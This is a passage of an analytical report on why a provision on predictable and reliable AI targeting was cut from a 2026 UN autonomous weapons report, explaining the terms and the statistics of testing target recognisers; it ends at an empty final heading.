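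The paragraph numbers in Türkiye's statement suggest that some of the deletions predate that session, but it is unclear whether 39(c) was among them.

The main source on the closed-door talks is the *Washington Post* report of 26 September, which relied on three sources and on documents. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) summarizes it in detail in English. By the *Post*'s account, American and Russian diplomats "hammered away at the document" for roughly 15 hours with the cameras off. Each government had about ten lawyers there, nearly twice the presence of other delegations, and the changes came so fast that smaller delegations could not keep up. 凤凰网's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same report, adds that civil society observers had left the room.

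The number of lawyers and the pace of the changes matter more than the closed doors, because a delegation of two or three people cannot check the legal effect of twenty edits in an evening. Closed consultations were not new. The Chair had held them for the treaty's parties alone on earlier evenings, and Stop Killer Robots mentioned on Thursday that it would not be present at that night's. Only the *Post* reports the number of lawyers. Austria partly supported the rest of its account at the preparatory meeting, where it complained of deleted paragraphs and of "partly fundamental changes" brought at the last minute by "a few delegations", which it did not name.

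### Did the United States and Russia delete it?

Before the *Post*'s report, while the talks were still going on, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) cited two diplomatic sources who said that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions to a draft that most countries supported. A senior diplomat said the American position had hardened over the previous six months. Two diplomats said Washington had formally asked at least six countries for their backing, which one of the diplomats took as a sign that Washington wanted a consensus.

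The removal of other provisions fits this account. On Thursday the United States said it could not accept the paragraph on reviewing weapons after modification, and Russia wanted it deleted. Ireland reported the following week that the paragraph had been removed. The United States and Israel asked on Wednesday to strike the closing paragraph on design and development, Russia did the same on Thursday, and that paragraph was also removed.

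The evidence that the United States wanted 39(c) removed is stronger than the evidence that Russia did. A day before the passage disappeared, the United States said publicly that it preferred to delete it. Russia's recorded objection was to undefined terms, and the claim that it worked to remove the passage depends on the *Post*'s sources and documents. The published summaries do not establish which of the two governments proposed striking the sentence, or who resisted.

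Besides the United States and Russia, Israel openly supported deletion, while China and India had wanted some of the terms removed or reworked. According to AFP, Lex International, a philanthropic group in Geneva, criticised the positions of the United States, Russia, India and Israel. The *Post* lists the reference to ethical considerations among the American and Russian deletions. Canada had also said on Wednesday that it would prefer to delete that phrase, on the grounds that the law of war does not oblige anyone to consider ethics in operating a weapon.

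No government could delete anything alone, because every party had to accept the final report, and any state that had defended 39(c) could have refused. The United States and Russia wanted an agreed report, but they were content with existing law and could have accepted failure. The states that wanted a treaty would have lost three years of work and the text they hoped to negotiate from. Norway had warned against any further weakening but joined the consensus. Panama said afterwards that the need for consensus had led the group to adopt a report with "very important gaps". Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the result "significantly watered down" but still described it as offering a way forward.

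Russia benefited from the same rule again in November. Most states at the Review Conference wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, but an all-night session failed to overcome Russian objections, and the conference settled for a much weaker mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a report in *The Guardian*.

39(c) was cut mainly because the United States and Russia insisted on it, though their stated reasons differed. A few other governments helped them, and the remaining parties accepted the cut because they preferred a weaker report to none.

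Neither government has explained the deletion in the available statements and press reports. NV reports that the US State Department and the Russian Foreign Ministry did not respond to the *Post*. At the preparatory meeting, the United States praised the report and said that the group had run out of time on some issues. It gave two examples, how existing rules apply to autonomous weapons and when states should review modified ones. It did not mention predictability or reliability. Russia said that human control is important for complying with the law of war and that each state should decide what form that control takes.

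## What do "predictable" and "reliable" mean for an AI targeting system?

The definitions that the Nottingham University speaker read out on 3 September are usable, and the one for reliability is close to the one engineers have long used. They leave open the large question of whether people must foresee each strike or only how often the weapon will go wrong.

The table paraphrases the definitions from the United Nations transcript. Its last column applies them to an imaginary munition that circles over an area, uses a camera to search for truck-mounted rocket launchers, and dives on one without human approval.

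| Property | Definition offered on 3 September | Question about the munition |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability | Recording, keeping and reconstructing the weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour | Can investigators establish afterwards what the camera recorded and how the software classified it? |
| Reliability | The probability that the weapon functions correctly and has its anticipated effects | How often does it attack launchers and leave other vehicles alone? |
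| Predictability | Reliably anticipating outputs, behaviour and performance under foreseeable conditions of use | Can the crew tell beforehand what it will attack here, today? |
| Explainability | Understanding inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance under foreseeable conditions of use | Can anyone say why it took this truck for a launcher? |

The speaker wanted the terms in this order instead of the draft's. This order makes practical sense because nobody can count a weapon's errors without records, and there is little basis for a forecast until the errors are counted. The wording is slightly circular, since predictability means "reliably" anticipating and reliability includes "anticipated" effects, but that would be easy to fix.

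### Reliability is the more settled term

NIST, the US government's standards institute, takes its definition of reliability for AI systems from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. An item is reliable if it can perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Nottingham's definition also requires correct performance but omits the time and conditions, without which a reliability figure means little. For example, if a munition correctly classifies 98 of 100 vehicles over open desert at noon, its reliability in a town at dusk is still unknown.

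Somebody also has to define failure. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability is valid only with a definition of failure, a specified range of operating conditions and documented evidence. For the munition, the definition is the contentious part. The munition can miss a launcher or dive on a civilian truck, and a manufacturer that counts both as the same kind of failure could report a high reliability figure for a weapon that hits trucks fairly often. It may also break off an attack because the image is unclear. An artillery officer might count that as a wasted munition, but Pan and colleagues, writing about generative AI, would count it as a success when a system detects that its grounds are insufficient and abstains.

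The recogniser is also only one component of the system. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures of a module or system may not correspond directly to its operational performance. A network that classifies photographs well does not help much if the munition loses track of a vehicle behind a building and starts tracking the one next to it.

Military documents use "reliable" much as engineers do. The US Defense Department's 2020 ethical principles for AI and NATO's 2021 principles of responsible use both tie reliability to explicit, well-defined uses and to testing within those uses. Both also include traceability, but mainly in the sense of understandable methods and sources, which would not by itself give an investigator the record of a particular strike. Neither has a principle called predictability. Delegates also had other vocabularies available. Reaching Critical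 Will lists a 2025 working paper in which Brazil discussed using a robotics standard from the engineers' association IEEE as a building block. The standard is an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines concepts and the relations between them.

Predictability has been harder to define. The ethicist Wendell Wallach raised it at the Geneva talks a decade ago. In *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2016), he noted that engineers had traditionally judged weapons by reliability and similar measures, and thought that defining predictability would help show whether autonomous weapons are more hazardous than existing ones. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, gave the everyday meaning, that AI should do what people expect. But *Mystery Machines*, UNIDIR's press release for the study, acknowledged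 "significant ambiguity" about what that means for an intelligent system and how to measure or enforce an appropriate level of predictability. Related terms also overlap. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, treats predictability and reliability as aspects of transparency, alongside explainability.

*UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) says that predictability is not a fixed or universally measurable quality, because it depends on the environment and on how well the particular operator can understand the system. A crew that has fired forty of the munitions may foresee what the next one will do over a given valley when a new crew cannot. A laboratory can measure the munition's reliability under stated conditions, but it cannot certify it as predictable for everyone who might use it. So the objection about vagueness has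 some force against "predictable" and very little against "reliable", which Russia had left off its list of undefined terms.

### How the munition decides

The camera turns each image into a grid of numbers for the brightness or colour of each point. A neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values called weights, combines these numbers in successive layers of arithmetic to produce a score between 0 and 1 for "rocket launcher". If a vehicle scores above a threshold that people set beforehand, say 0.9, the munition dives on it. Otherwise it keeps searching.

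In supervised learning, developers collect images that people have labelled as launchers or as other vehicles, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights until its scores mostly match the labels, so nobody writes the rule that turns an image into a score. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) describes the common practice of splitting the labelled images at random into a training set and a test set. This guards against a network that has merely memorised its training images, but not against a peculiarity of the whole collection. If nearly all the launchers stand on sand and nearly all the civilian trucks on asphalt, a network can do well on both sets by relying on the ground beneath the vehicle.

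Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases another. At 0.97, fewer civilian trucks score high enough to be attacked, but the munition also passes over more real launchers. The score looks like a probability but may not be one. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses the term calibration for the match between a system's stated confidence and its success rate. In a well-calibrated system, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A badly calibrated recogniser could give every vehicle in a group a score of 0.95 when only 70% of them are launchers.

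Some anti-vehicle mines explode when the magnetic field around them changes by more than a set amount. Their designers chose that rule and can say in advance that any large mass of steel passing close enough will set them off, including a bus. All the mines' mistakes follow from one physical quantity. The AI munition's score, by contrast, depends on thousands of values at once. To find out whether a truck loaded with irrigation pipes scores above 0.9, engineers first have to think of that case, and then they generally have to test it from several angles and in different light. Pan and colleagues draw a similar contrast between older expert systems, whose rules of inference people could read, and today's generative models.

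The mine is therefore more predictable than the munition, but it is far more dangerous on a road that civilians share. Predictability lets people keep a weapon away from places where its errors would kill someone, but it does not help the weapon distinguish civilians from military targets.

Subparagraph 39(c) applied the same wording to weapons that follow fixed rules and weapons that use machine learning to recognise targets. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) criticises existing treaties, principles and deployment norms for not distinguishing conventional autonomous weapons from AI-powered ones, which may misclassify targets in unfamiliar conditions. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) notes that anti-radar and anti-ship weapons have selected their own targets for years. It argues that when a weapon is autonomous only in the final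 stage of an attack, the concerns are mostly about reliability, predictability and targeting errors. If so, the deleted passage addressed most of the concerns about such weapons.

### Three things that people call predictable

One meaning of "predictable" is repeatable, meaning that the same input gives the same output. With fixed weights the munition is repeatable, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware. This is only limited reassurance, because no two flights produce identical images, and a small change in angle or shadow may move a truck's score from 0.88 to 0.92. In March, Stop Killer Robots warned the expert group that realistic simulations can only indicate how "simpler, deterministic" weapons will behave. Simplicity matters more here than determinism, because a fixed neural network is deterministic and people still have great difficulty foreseeing its errors.

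Rabanser and colleagues measure a closely related property in AI agents that carry out software tasks by giving an agent the same task many times. If *p* is the share of attempts that succeed, the consistency score for that task is (2*p* − 1)². The score is 0 when the agent succeeds half the time and 1 when it always succeeds or always fails, so a munition that mistook every pipe truck for a launcher would score 1.

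Robustness means that performance stays steady when conditions change. The same researchers measure it by dividing accuracy under altered conditions by accuracy under normal ones and capping the result at 1. A munition that classifies 96% of vehicles correctly in clear weather and 72% in rain would score 0.75. A less accurate munition that classifies 60% correctly in both conditions would score 1.

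A crew cannot use either figure to predict what the munition will do over a particular village this afternoon. Suppose two versions of it have the same average reliability, each mistaking 2 in every 100 civilian trucks for launchers. The first makes this mistake only with pipe trucks, while the second makes it with every kind of truck, in no pattern that anyone can find. A crew that knows about the first version's weakness can check whether farmers in the area are moving pipes, and hold back if they are. A crew with the second version knows only that about one civilian truck in fifty will be mistaken for a launcher. If nobody has discovered the weakness for pipe trucks, the first crew is no better off.

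The scattered errors may be closer to the normal case. Holland Michel, quoted by UNIDIR on the release of a later study, called the failure modes of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". Firing more munitions does not average the errors out. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which AI agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so it is wrong to multiply their separate reliabilities. By the same logic, if one munition in a salvo mistakes a pipe truck for a launcher, the others probably will too.

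Nottingham's definition of predictability covers "outputs, behavior, and performance" but does not distinguish between them. The crew with the scattered errors can anticipate the munition's performance, at two mistakes in a hundred trucks, but not any individual output. The definition does not settle whether that weapon is predictable. Predictability adds little to a well-measured reliability if foreseeing performance is enough, but hardly any learned recogniser will qualify if people must foresee every output, which was Türkiye's objection. Under a reading between the two, a weapon would be predictable if the people using it knew which kinds of object it confuses with its target, and under what conditions. That reading seems the most useful for a commander, and a drafter could state it in one sentence.

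AI researchers also use "predictable" in a sense that could mislead a diplomat. Rabanser and colleagues call a system predictable if it can recognise when it is likely to fail, so that low confidence prompts the user to check. No one checks a munition's confidence scores in flight, so they help only if the designers make the weapon break off its attack when confidence is low. Even that would not protect a pipe truck that scores 0.96. The researchers also tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Those models were run as software agents, so the result has little direct bearing on munitions, but it shows that capability can improve in practice without a matching improvement in reliability.

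### Records and reasons

Even a very accurate munition can leave nothing to examine, because its explosion destroys any log on board. A traceable version would have to transmit its record before impact. A useful record would include the image, the score, the threshold, the software version, the position and the time. Without it, investigators looking at a burnt-out truck could not work out who was responsible, because they would not know whether the network had scored the truck as a launcher, somebody had lowered the threshold that morning, or a guidance fault had sent the munition to the wrong vehicle.

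How much to record is a fairly ordinary choice. In the United Nations transcript of 2 September, Utrecht University proposed logs "sufficient" for states to review how the weapon functioned. That wording sets the purpose of the logs and leaves their format to each military.

Explainability concerns the reason for the score. Nottingham defined it as understanding but didn't specify who should understand. The United Kingdom had suggested the day before that performance, behaviour and outputs should be explainable to the people who make decisions about developing and using the system. An engineer who has to retrain the network needs to know that the parallel lines of the pipes raised the score, while a lieutenant mainly needs to know that the system has trouble with pipe trucks.

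An explanation can also be wrong. Pan and colleagues warn that the reasoning a generative system writes out may not match the process that produced its answer, even when the answer is correct. After a strike, such an explanation would be worse than none, because investigators might believe it. Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) asks whether an AI process can count as discriminating at all if nobody can explain its outcome. Judged by results alone, it could, because a recogniser may tell launchers from trucks very well even if its makers cannot explain how. But they would lack grounds for expecting it to keep doing so somewhere new.

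### What changes when the model changes

Each of these properties belongs to a particular version of the software. Suppose the engineers learn about the pipe trucks, add several thousand pictures of them to the training data and retrain the network. Retraining can change all of the weights. The new version will probably classify pipe trucks better, but it may misclassify cement mixers that the old one got right, and some of what crews have learned from experience is now out of date. Pan and colleagues hold that evidence from an earlier configuration may no longer be valid after a change, and that developers should document the change and retest whatever it affects. With a neural network, it is hard to tell in advance which parts of the system's performance will stay the same.

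Learning during use is more disruptive. If the munition adjusts its own weights in flight, the same truck may score 0.70 in the morning and 0.93 in the afternoon, and two munitions from the same crate will gradually come to behave differently. Investigators would then need the weights from the moment of the strike as well as the image. Pan and colleagues suggest treating each change that a system makes to itself and keeps as a new version that has to qualify again, but no army could requalify a weapon between one target and the next.

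A rule requiring designers to freeze the weights before launch would be easy to write and fairly easy to check. The December 2025 provision against weapons changing their own mission parameters came close to such a rule, but it is unclear whether a recogniser's weights count as mission parameters.

A weapon can become less reliable even when its network's weights are frozen, because its surroundings change. A new model of lorry may appear on the roads, or the enemy may start covering its launchers with tarpaulins. The images the network receives then no longer resemble those it was trained on, a problem called distribution shift.

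### Adequate for which use?

The Nottingham speaker also objected that nobody could tell what standard "adequately reliable" set. The phrase has no definite meaning until someone specifies a use. Australia had given informed and lawful use as the purpose, but how much predictability that requires depends on where the weapon flies and what else is there.

Suppose the munition's score passes the threshold for 90% of launchers and for 1% of civilian trucks. In a desert valley with ten launchers and twenty trucks, it would on average pick out nine launchers and 0.2 trucks, so about 2% of the vehicles it picked out would be civilian. Around a city with ten launchers and 2,000 trucks, the same munition with the same error rates would on average pick out nine launchers and twenty trucks, so about 69% would be civilian.

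Duration has a similar effect, because a longer flight brings more vehicles into view. If each truck has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being classified as a launcher, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* trucks is misclassified is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is about 10% for 100 trucks and 63% for 1,000. Real errors are not independent, so the chance could be much higher than this for a convoy of pipe trucks and much lower on a road without any.

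Some targets also change legal status without changing appearance. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but returns to purely civilian use before the strike. A system that recognised buses perfectly would still hit it unlawfully. The ICRC therefore wanted to restore the limit to objects that are military by nature. For those objects, recognising the target adequately comes much closer to deciding adequately whether to attack it.

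A reliability requirement also needs a standard to compare the weapon with. One candidate is the performance of a trained crew, which Türkiye might have suggested when it counted the "human operator" among the complex systems that nobody can guarantee. Another is the weapon that the army would otherwise have used, perhaps an unguided rocket. A third is a fixed number. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A single rate works for airliners partly because one flight hour is much like another, but it means little for the munition because conditions in the desert valley and the city differ so much. A state could instead declare the target type, area, duration and civilian traffic for which it considers a weapon adequate, and give the weapon's error rates for that use.

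The law of war probably sets a minimum for predictability and reliability. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* argues that if a weapon is unreliable or unpredictable to a significant degree, it is hard to see how anyone could direct it at a specific military target. "Significant" is no more exact than "adequately", and under 39(c) each state would have judged for itself whether its weapons were good enough.

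That judgement affects who is responsible for mistakes. Spazian and colleagues observe that people who must understand and anticipate an autonomous weapon may bear a heavier responsibility for its effects than they would for those of a conventional weapon. They add that knowing all such systems fail may be enough to anticipate harm, even when nobody knows how or when it will happen. For example, a commander who has read that the system mistakes one truck in fifty for a launcher can hardly claim that such an error was unforeseeable.

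## How much testing would show that a targeting system is reliable?

An army that wants 95% confidence that a munition mistakes fewer than 1 in 100 civilian trucks for rocket launchers has to show it 299 trucks and see no mistakes. For fewer than 1 in 1,000, it needs 2,995 trucks. A well-funded test programme could manage either number. But the result holds only for the tested conditions and software version, and only against an enemy who does nothing to confuse the munition. Covering more conditions, software versions and enemy tactics soon takes more trials than an army can run.

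### How long a clean run has to be

Suppose the munition has a fixed chance *p* of mistaking a civilian truck for a launcher, and that its result with one truck has no bearing on the next. The chance that it gets through *n* trucks without a mistake is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers want a run so long that a munition with an error rate of *p* or worse would rarely complete it. If *C* is the confidence they want, they need

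(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*, which gives *n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*).

For *p* = 0.01 and *C* = 0.95, the right-hand side is 298.1, so they need 299 trucks. At 95% confidence and small error rates, 3 divided by *p* is a good approximation of the number needed.

If the system makes a mistake during the test, the test has to be longer. With one mistake allowed, the condition becomes (1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 1 − *C*, which adds the probability of exactly one mistake to the probability of no mistakes.

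| Error rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Trials with no mistake | With one mistake | With two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

Testers have to choose a column before they start. If they plan 299 trials but extend them to 473 after one mistake, a munition with a true error rate of 1% has two chances to pass, and it will pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Starting again after each failed series is much worse. A manufacturer that may run the 299-truck series up to 14 times has a better than even chance of passing with the same munition. A certificate therefore means little unless it gives how many series the manufacturer ran.

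The clean-run test can also fail weapons that meet the requirement. A munition with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, would get through 299 trucks without a mistake only 22% of the time. It would have a better chance of passing a longer test that allows a few mistakes.

Tests on trucks measure only how often the munition attacks things it should leave alone. To measure how often it overlooks launchers, testers have to show it launchers, and 59 in a row without a miss would put the miss rate below 5%.

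"95% confidence" is easy to overinterpret. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) preferred to ask what an observer should expect to happen next. They showed that if a program has run for some period without failing and the observer knows nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another period of the same length without failing is only one half. Similarly, after the munition has gone 299 trucks without a mistake, there is about an even chance of at least one mistake in the next 299.

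### The limits that engineers found in the 1990s

No number of trials can show that an error rate is zero, and in practice testing can't confirm very low rates either. The classic calculation is in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli. It considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission, a typical requirement for aircraft controls. Such a system fails on average once in about ten billion hours. Someone testing one copy would expect to wait more than 1.1 million years for the first failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

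Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion and did not expect better statistics to change it, because the problem is too little evidence. In one of their examples, an observer needs a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only a thousand. The observer essentially has to believe before the test begins that the system meets the million-hour requirement.

Both papers are about "ultra-high" reliability, which Butler and Finelli put at fewer than one failure in ten million hours, so neither shows that testing a munition for error rates of 1% or 0.1% is hopeless. Butler and Finelli accepted that experiments can settle questions about much less reliable systems, which fail often enough to produce data. An army can therefore test whether a recogniser misidentifies one truck in a hundred.

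The limits on what testing can show become a problem again when a government considers a whole war instead of a single encounter. If its munitions will scan a million civilian vehicles and it wants to expect no more than one wrong attack, the error rate can be no higher than one in a million. Showing that would take tests on nearly three million trucks without a wrong attack. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Showing even that rate takes 29,956 trials without a failure. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, most strongly at its highest safety level, but also recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

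### Five factors and 1,024 combinations

Testing the munition on 299 trucks without an error covers only the conditions used in the test. Suppose its designers think that five factors affect recognition: light, weather, background, viewing angle and whatever covers the vehicle. With four levels of each (for light, say, noon, low sun, dusk and night), there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Ruling out an error rate of 1% in every combination, at 299 trials each, would take 306,176 trials. Ruling out 0.1% would take over three million.

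Instead of seeking a separate result for each condition, testers can draw 299 encounters at random, in the proportions they expect in use, and rule out an average error rate of 1% across all conditions. This is sound if the proportions are right, but the average can be below 1% even if the munition always fails in a rare condition. A condition that arises in 3 of every 1,000 encounters will be absent from 299 random trials about 41% of the time.

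Experimental design lets testers use fewer combinations. With five factors at four levels each, they can choose 16 combinations so that every pair of levels from different factors, such as dusk with rain or rain with asphalt, occurs exactly once. At 299 trials per combination, that takes 4,784 trials. But these 16 combinations include only a quarter of the possible triples of levels. If the munition confuses trucks with launchers only at dusk, in rain and on asphalt, there is a three-in-four chance that nobody tests that case. A design that includes every triple needs 64 combinations and 19,136 trials.

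To draw conclusions about the combinations they skipped, testers need a statistical model. The simplest treats each level as multiplying the odds of a mistake by a fixed factor, so that rain raises the odds by the same factor at noon as at dusk. This model has 16 numbers to estimate. Giving every pair of levels its own effect raises that to 106, and allowing all possible interactions raises it to 1,024, the number of combinations. Testers can use the smaller models only by assuming that the more complicated interactions are small.

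Littlewood and Strigini give a reason to distrust this assumption. A mechanical engineer can overload a part and, if it holds, infer that it will survive normal loads. They argue that software lacks the continuity this inference relies on, because its failures come from particular, non-obvious combinations of events and seldom from too much of one identifiable stress. They were writing about conventional programs, and a neural network's score for a truck may change more smoothly from scene to scene than their argument suggests. But a small change in the score near the munition's threshold can still determine whether it attacks.

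Testers can make some use of the scores. With a threshold of 0.9, a truck that scores 0.88 is a near miss and one that scores 0.30 is not, although both count as successes. Every trial therefore adds useful data to a model fitted to the scores, while a model fitted to mistakes has almost no data when mistakes are rare. But the model fitted to scores depends on an assumption about how the highest scores are distributed, and an unusual group, such as trucks loaded with irrigation pipes, may not follow that pattern. The best check is to use the model to predict the results for several untested combinations and then test them.

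### How a good score can mean mostly wrong targets

Suppose a recogniser detects 95% of military vehicles and raises a false alarm for 2% of civilian ones. Its developers test it on 500 of each. An army then uses it over a road where 10 of 1,000 vehicles are military.

| | Test: 500 military, 500 civilian | Road: 10 military, 990 civilian |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles nominated as targets | 475 | 9.5 |
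| Civilian vehicles nominated as targets | 10 | 19.8 |
| Share of nominations that are wrong | 2% | 68% |
| Share of all vehicles classified correctly | 96.5% | 98% |

On the road, two in three of the vehicles it identifies as targets are civilian, only because civilian vehicles are much more common there than in the test. A munition that met these vehicles in random order and attacked the first one it identified as a target would have about a two-in-three chance of hitting a civilian vehicle.

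A developer could truthfully advertise that 98% of the nominations in the test were correct, but that figure depends on the even split between military and civilian vehicles, which the developer chose. Overall accuracy is no better a guide, because it rises slightly on the road, where a device that never nominated anything would score 99%. A buyer needs the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately, along with an estimate of the traffic where the army plans to use the weapon.

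By the same calculation, the false-alarm rate has to fall from 2% to about 0.1% for nine out of ten nominations on this road to be correct. To demonstrate that rate, testers need to run the system on roughly 2,800 civilian vehicles without a single false alarm. They can do this without firing anything, by carrying the camera and recogniser on an ordinary aircraft and recording what the software would have attacked. Civilian vehicles are quick to find on a busy road, but launchers, especially the enemy's, are much harder to obtain.

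### Three hundred trials that count as 55

All these numbers assume independent trials. Suppose testers fly over each of 30 trucks ten times, for 300 results. If the recogniser misidentifies a truck on one pass, it will probably misidentify it on the next. If results for the same truck have a correlation of 0.5, a standard correction from survey statistics divides the 300 by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5. The test is then equivalent to about 55 independent trials, and even if it produces no errors, it rules out only error rates above about 5%. More passes over the same trucks would hardly help, so the testers should find more trucks.

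Testing more munitions does not help much. Flying a hundred with identical software tests a hundred cameras and motors, but testers learn little more about how the munitions' shared network classifies trucks.

Identical software also affects how a swarm's mistakes are distributed. Suppose 20 munitions pass over the same truck, and each has a 1% chance of mistaking it for a launcher. If their mistakes were independent, about 18% of trucks would be attacked at least once, and hardly any would be attacked more than twice. If the munitions always made the same mistakes, 99% of trucks would be safe and the other 1% would be attacked by all 20. The average number of wrong attacks is the same in both cases, but when mistakes are shared, a commander who has seen 50 trucks pass unharmed may have no warning that the whole swarm will attack the next one.

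A designer might try to avoid this by using separate recognisers for the camera and an infrared sensor, and letting the munition attack only when both agree. If each misclassifies 2% of trucks and their errors are independent, both will misclassify only 0.04%. Engineers once had the same hope for ordinary software. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs. On average a version failed on 0.07% of them, but versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others for everyone. A truck half hidden under a tree is hard for both sensors. In the worst case the pair misclassifies 2% of trucks, as many as either recogniser alone, so testers have to measure the pair together.

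### An enemy who chooses the conditions

Random sampling works when the conditions of use come up by chance, as rain does. But an enemy who has captured a few munitions, or watched enough of them miss, will look for whatever confuses the recogniser and use it everywhere. Suppose the munition overlooks launchers only when they carry a certain striped tarpaulin, which appears in 1 of 1,000 test scenes, so its tested miss rate is very low. Within a month of discovering this, the enemy may have put the same tarpaulin on every launcher.

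Civilians may also be worse off if an army disguises its launchers as farm trucks, because its opponent then has a reason to lower the munition's threshold or retrain the network to attack things that look like farm trucks. Even a small change of either kind can raise the false-alarm rate on real farm trucks.

Testers can hire people to play the enemy and try to fool the system. This finds weaknesses that random trials would miss, but it yields no error rate. If the hired team fails for a month, that shows only that one team with one budget failed. Such results are better reported separately from those of random trials, because adding twenty deliberately hard cases would distort the average.

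### What an update does to the evidence

Littlewood and Strigini found that even the simplest software update, a repair to a single fault, undermines earlier results. The repair may introduce a new fault, and nobody can put an upper limit on the harm it might do. They wrote that engineers seem to have no way to be sure the program is at least as reliable as before, other than running it for a long time without a failure due to the repair.

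They also gave figures from testing a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing finds the common faults early, then takes longer and longer to find the rare ones. They reported that for some large systems, engineers eventually reach a stage where a repair is as likely to do harm as good.

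Retraining a neural network is a larger change than repairing one fault, and a good record with earlier updates gives only limited assurance about the next. For a development method that has succeeded all *n* times it has been used, Littlewood and Strigini give the expected chance of another success as (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), assuming no other knowledge. By that formula, a supplier whose last four updates were all sound has a one-in-six chance that the next one will be bad.

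A team can replay stored images to the new version overnight. This works as a test as long as the designers have never seen the images. Once they have studied the mistakes and trained the network to avoid them, the stored set becomes part of the training, and a perfect score on it is weak evidence that the system is reliable. Someone other than the designers has to hold the test images and keep adding new ones.

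A few participants in an informal consultation in January 2026 raised the problem of continuous updates. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, they wanted the text to require new training and technical support after changes to AI systems. These measures would help the crews but would not replace the missing trials.

### What simulation adds, and how to check the simulator

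At one second per simulated scene, a single computer could run all 306,176 trials in three and a half days. Testers can change only the sun's position, or put an ambulance beside a launcher without endangering anyone. They can also test a thousand patterns of tarpaulin before an enemy uses them.

Tests on simulated images are useful only if the recogniser responds to real images in the same way. Looking convincing to a person is not good evidence of this, since a network may react to textures or blur that people never notice. Testers can check by recording real scenes, rebuilding them in the simulator and comparing the recogniser's scores on each pair. Some of the real scenes should come from conditions that the simulator's builders did not use when they tuned it. Comparing only the averages is not enough, because the recogniser can make the same number of mistakes on real and simulated scenes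 but make them on different trucks.

The same arithmetic limits this check. Suppose the simulator predicts an error rate of 1%, and the munition makes 3 mistakes in 300 real trials. The two rates match, but the real result is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 0.2% and 2.9%. A million simulated trials would measure the simulated rate very precisely without narrowing that range. Comparing scores narrows it somewhat. The check also applies only to the conditions compared, so a simulator that does well in deserts still needs checking for snow.

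### Why delegates argued over "realistic"

Besides Ireland and the ICRC, several delegations regretted the absence of the word "realistic" from the August draft. Mexico wanted tests to reflect the unpredictability of real combat, according to the United Nations transcript for the afternoon of 2 September. Australia wanted the word restored so that people could have confidence in the system. Ukraine accepted the draft as it stood, but said that a realistic simulation must reproduce the actual circumstances of use.

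Other governments wanted to prescribe less. The United Kingdom proposed simulations only "when necessary", since other means might establish how a weapon will perform, and Spain would have accepted just "conducting testing and evaluation". Italy was flexible about the wording but wanted to keep references to testing before use and to simulations that reflect the operational environment, according to the United Nations transcript for that morning. The next day Russia, which objected to most of the terms in 39(c), offered a shorter sentence that included a fairly demanding phrase about testing, "realistic simulations in the expected operational environments", according to the United Nations transcript of 3 September.

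The Chair had a point when he called "realistic" ambiguous. The word usually describes how closely a single simulated scene resembles a real one. The ICRC's alternative, "representative", has a more exact meaning in statistics, and Littlewood and Strigini use it when they say that test results can predict performance in use only if the test cases are representative. A test is representative if conditions occur in it about as often as they will in use, or if testers know the proportions and correct for them. A simulator could have realistic trucks but no rain, or the right amount of rain but unrealistic trucks. An army needs tests that are both realistic and representative, but the August wording didn't require either.

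Utrecht University came closest to what a statistician would ask for. It noted that the draft had also lost the word "variable", and warned that the new wording would accept tests in a narrow range of environments. It suggested testing "within representative and anticipated operational environments, including by means of simulations", which would make simulation one method among several. The Chair had defended the draft's limit to simulations as a way to keep tests off the battlefield, but taken literally, it would also rule out the field trials needed to validate a simulator. The text could have excluded tests on the battlefield while still permitting them on a test range.

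### A reconstructed test plan for subparagraph 39(c)

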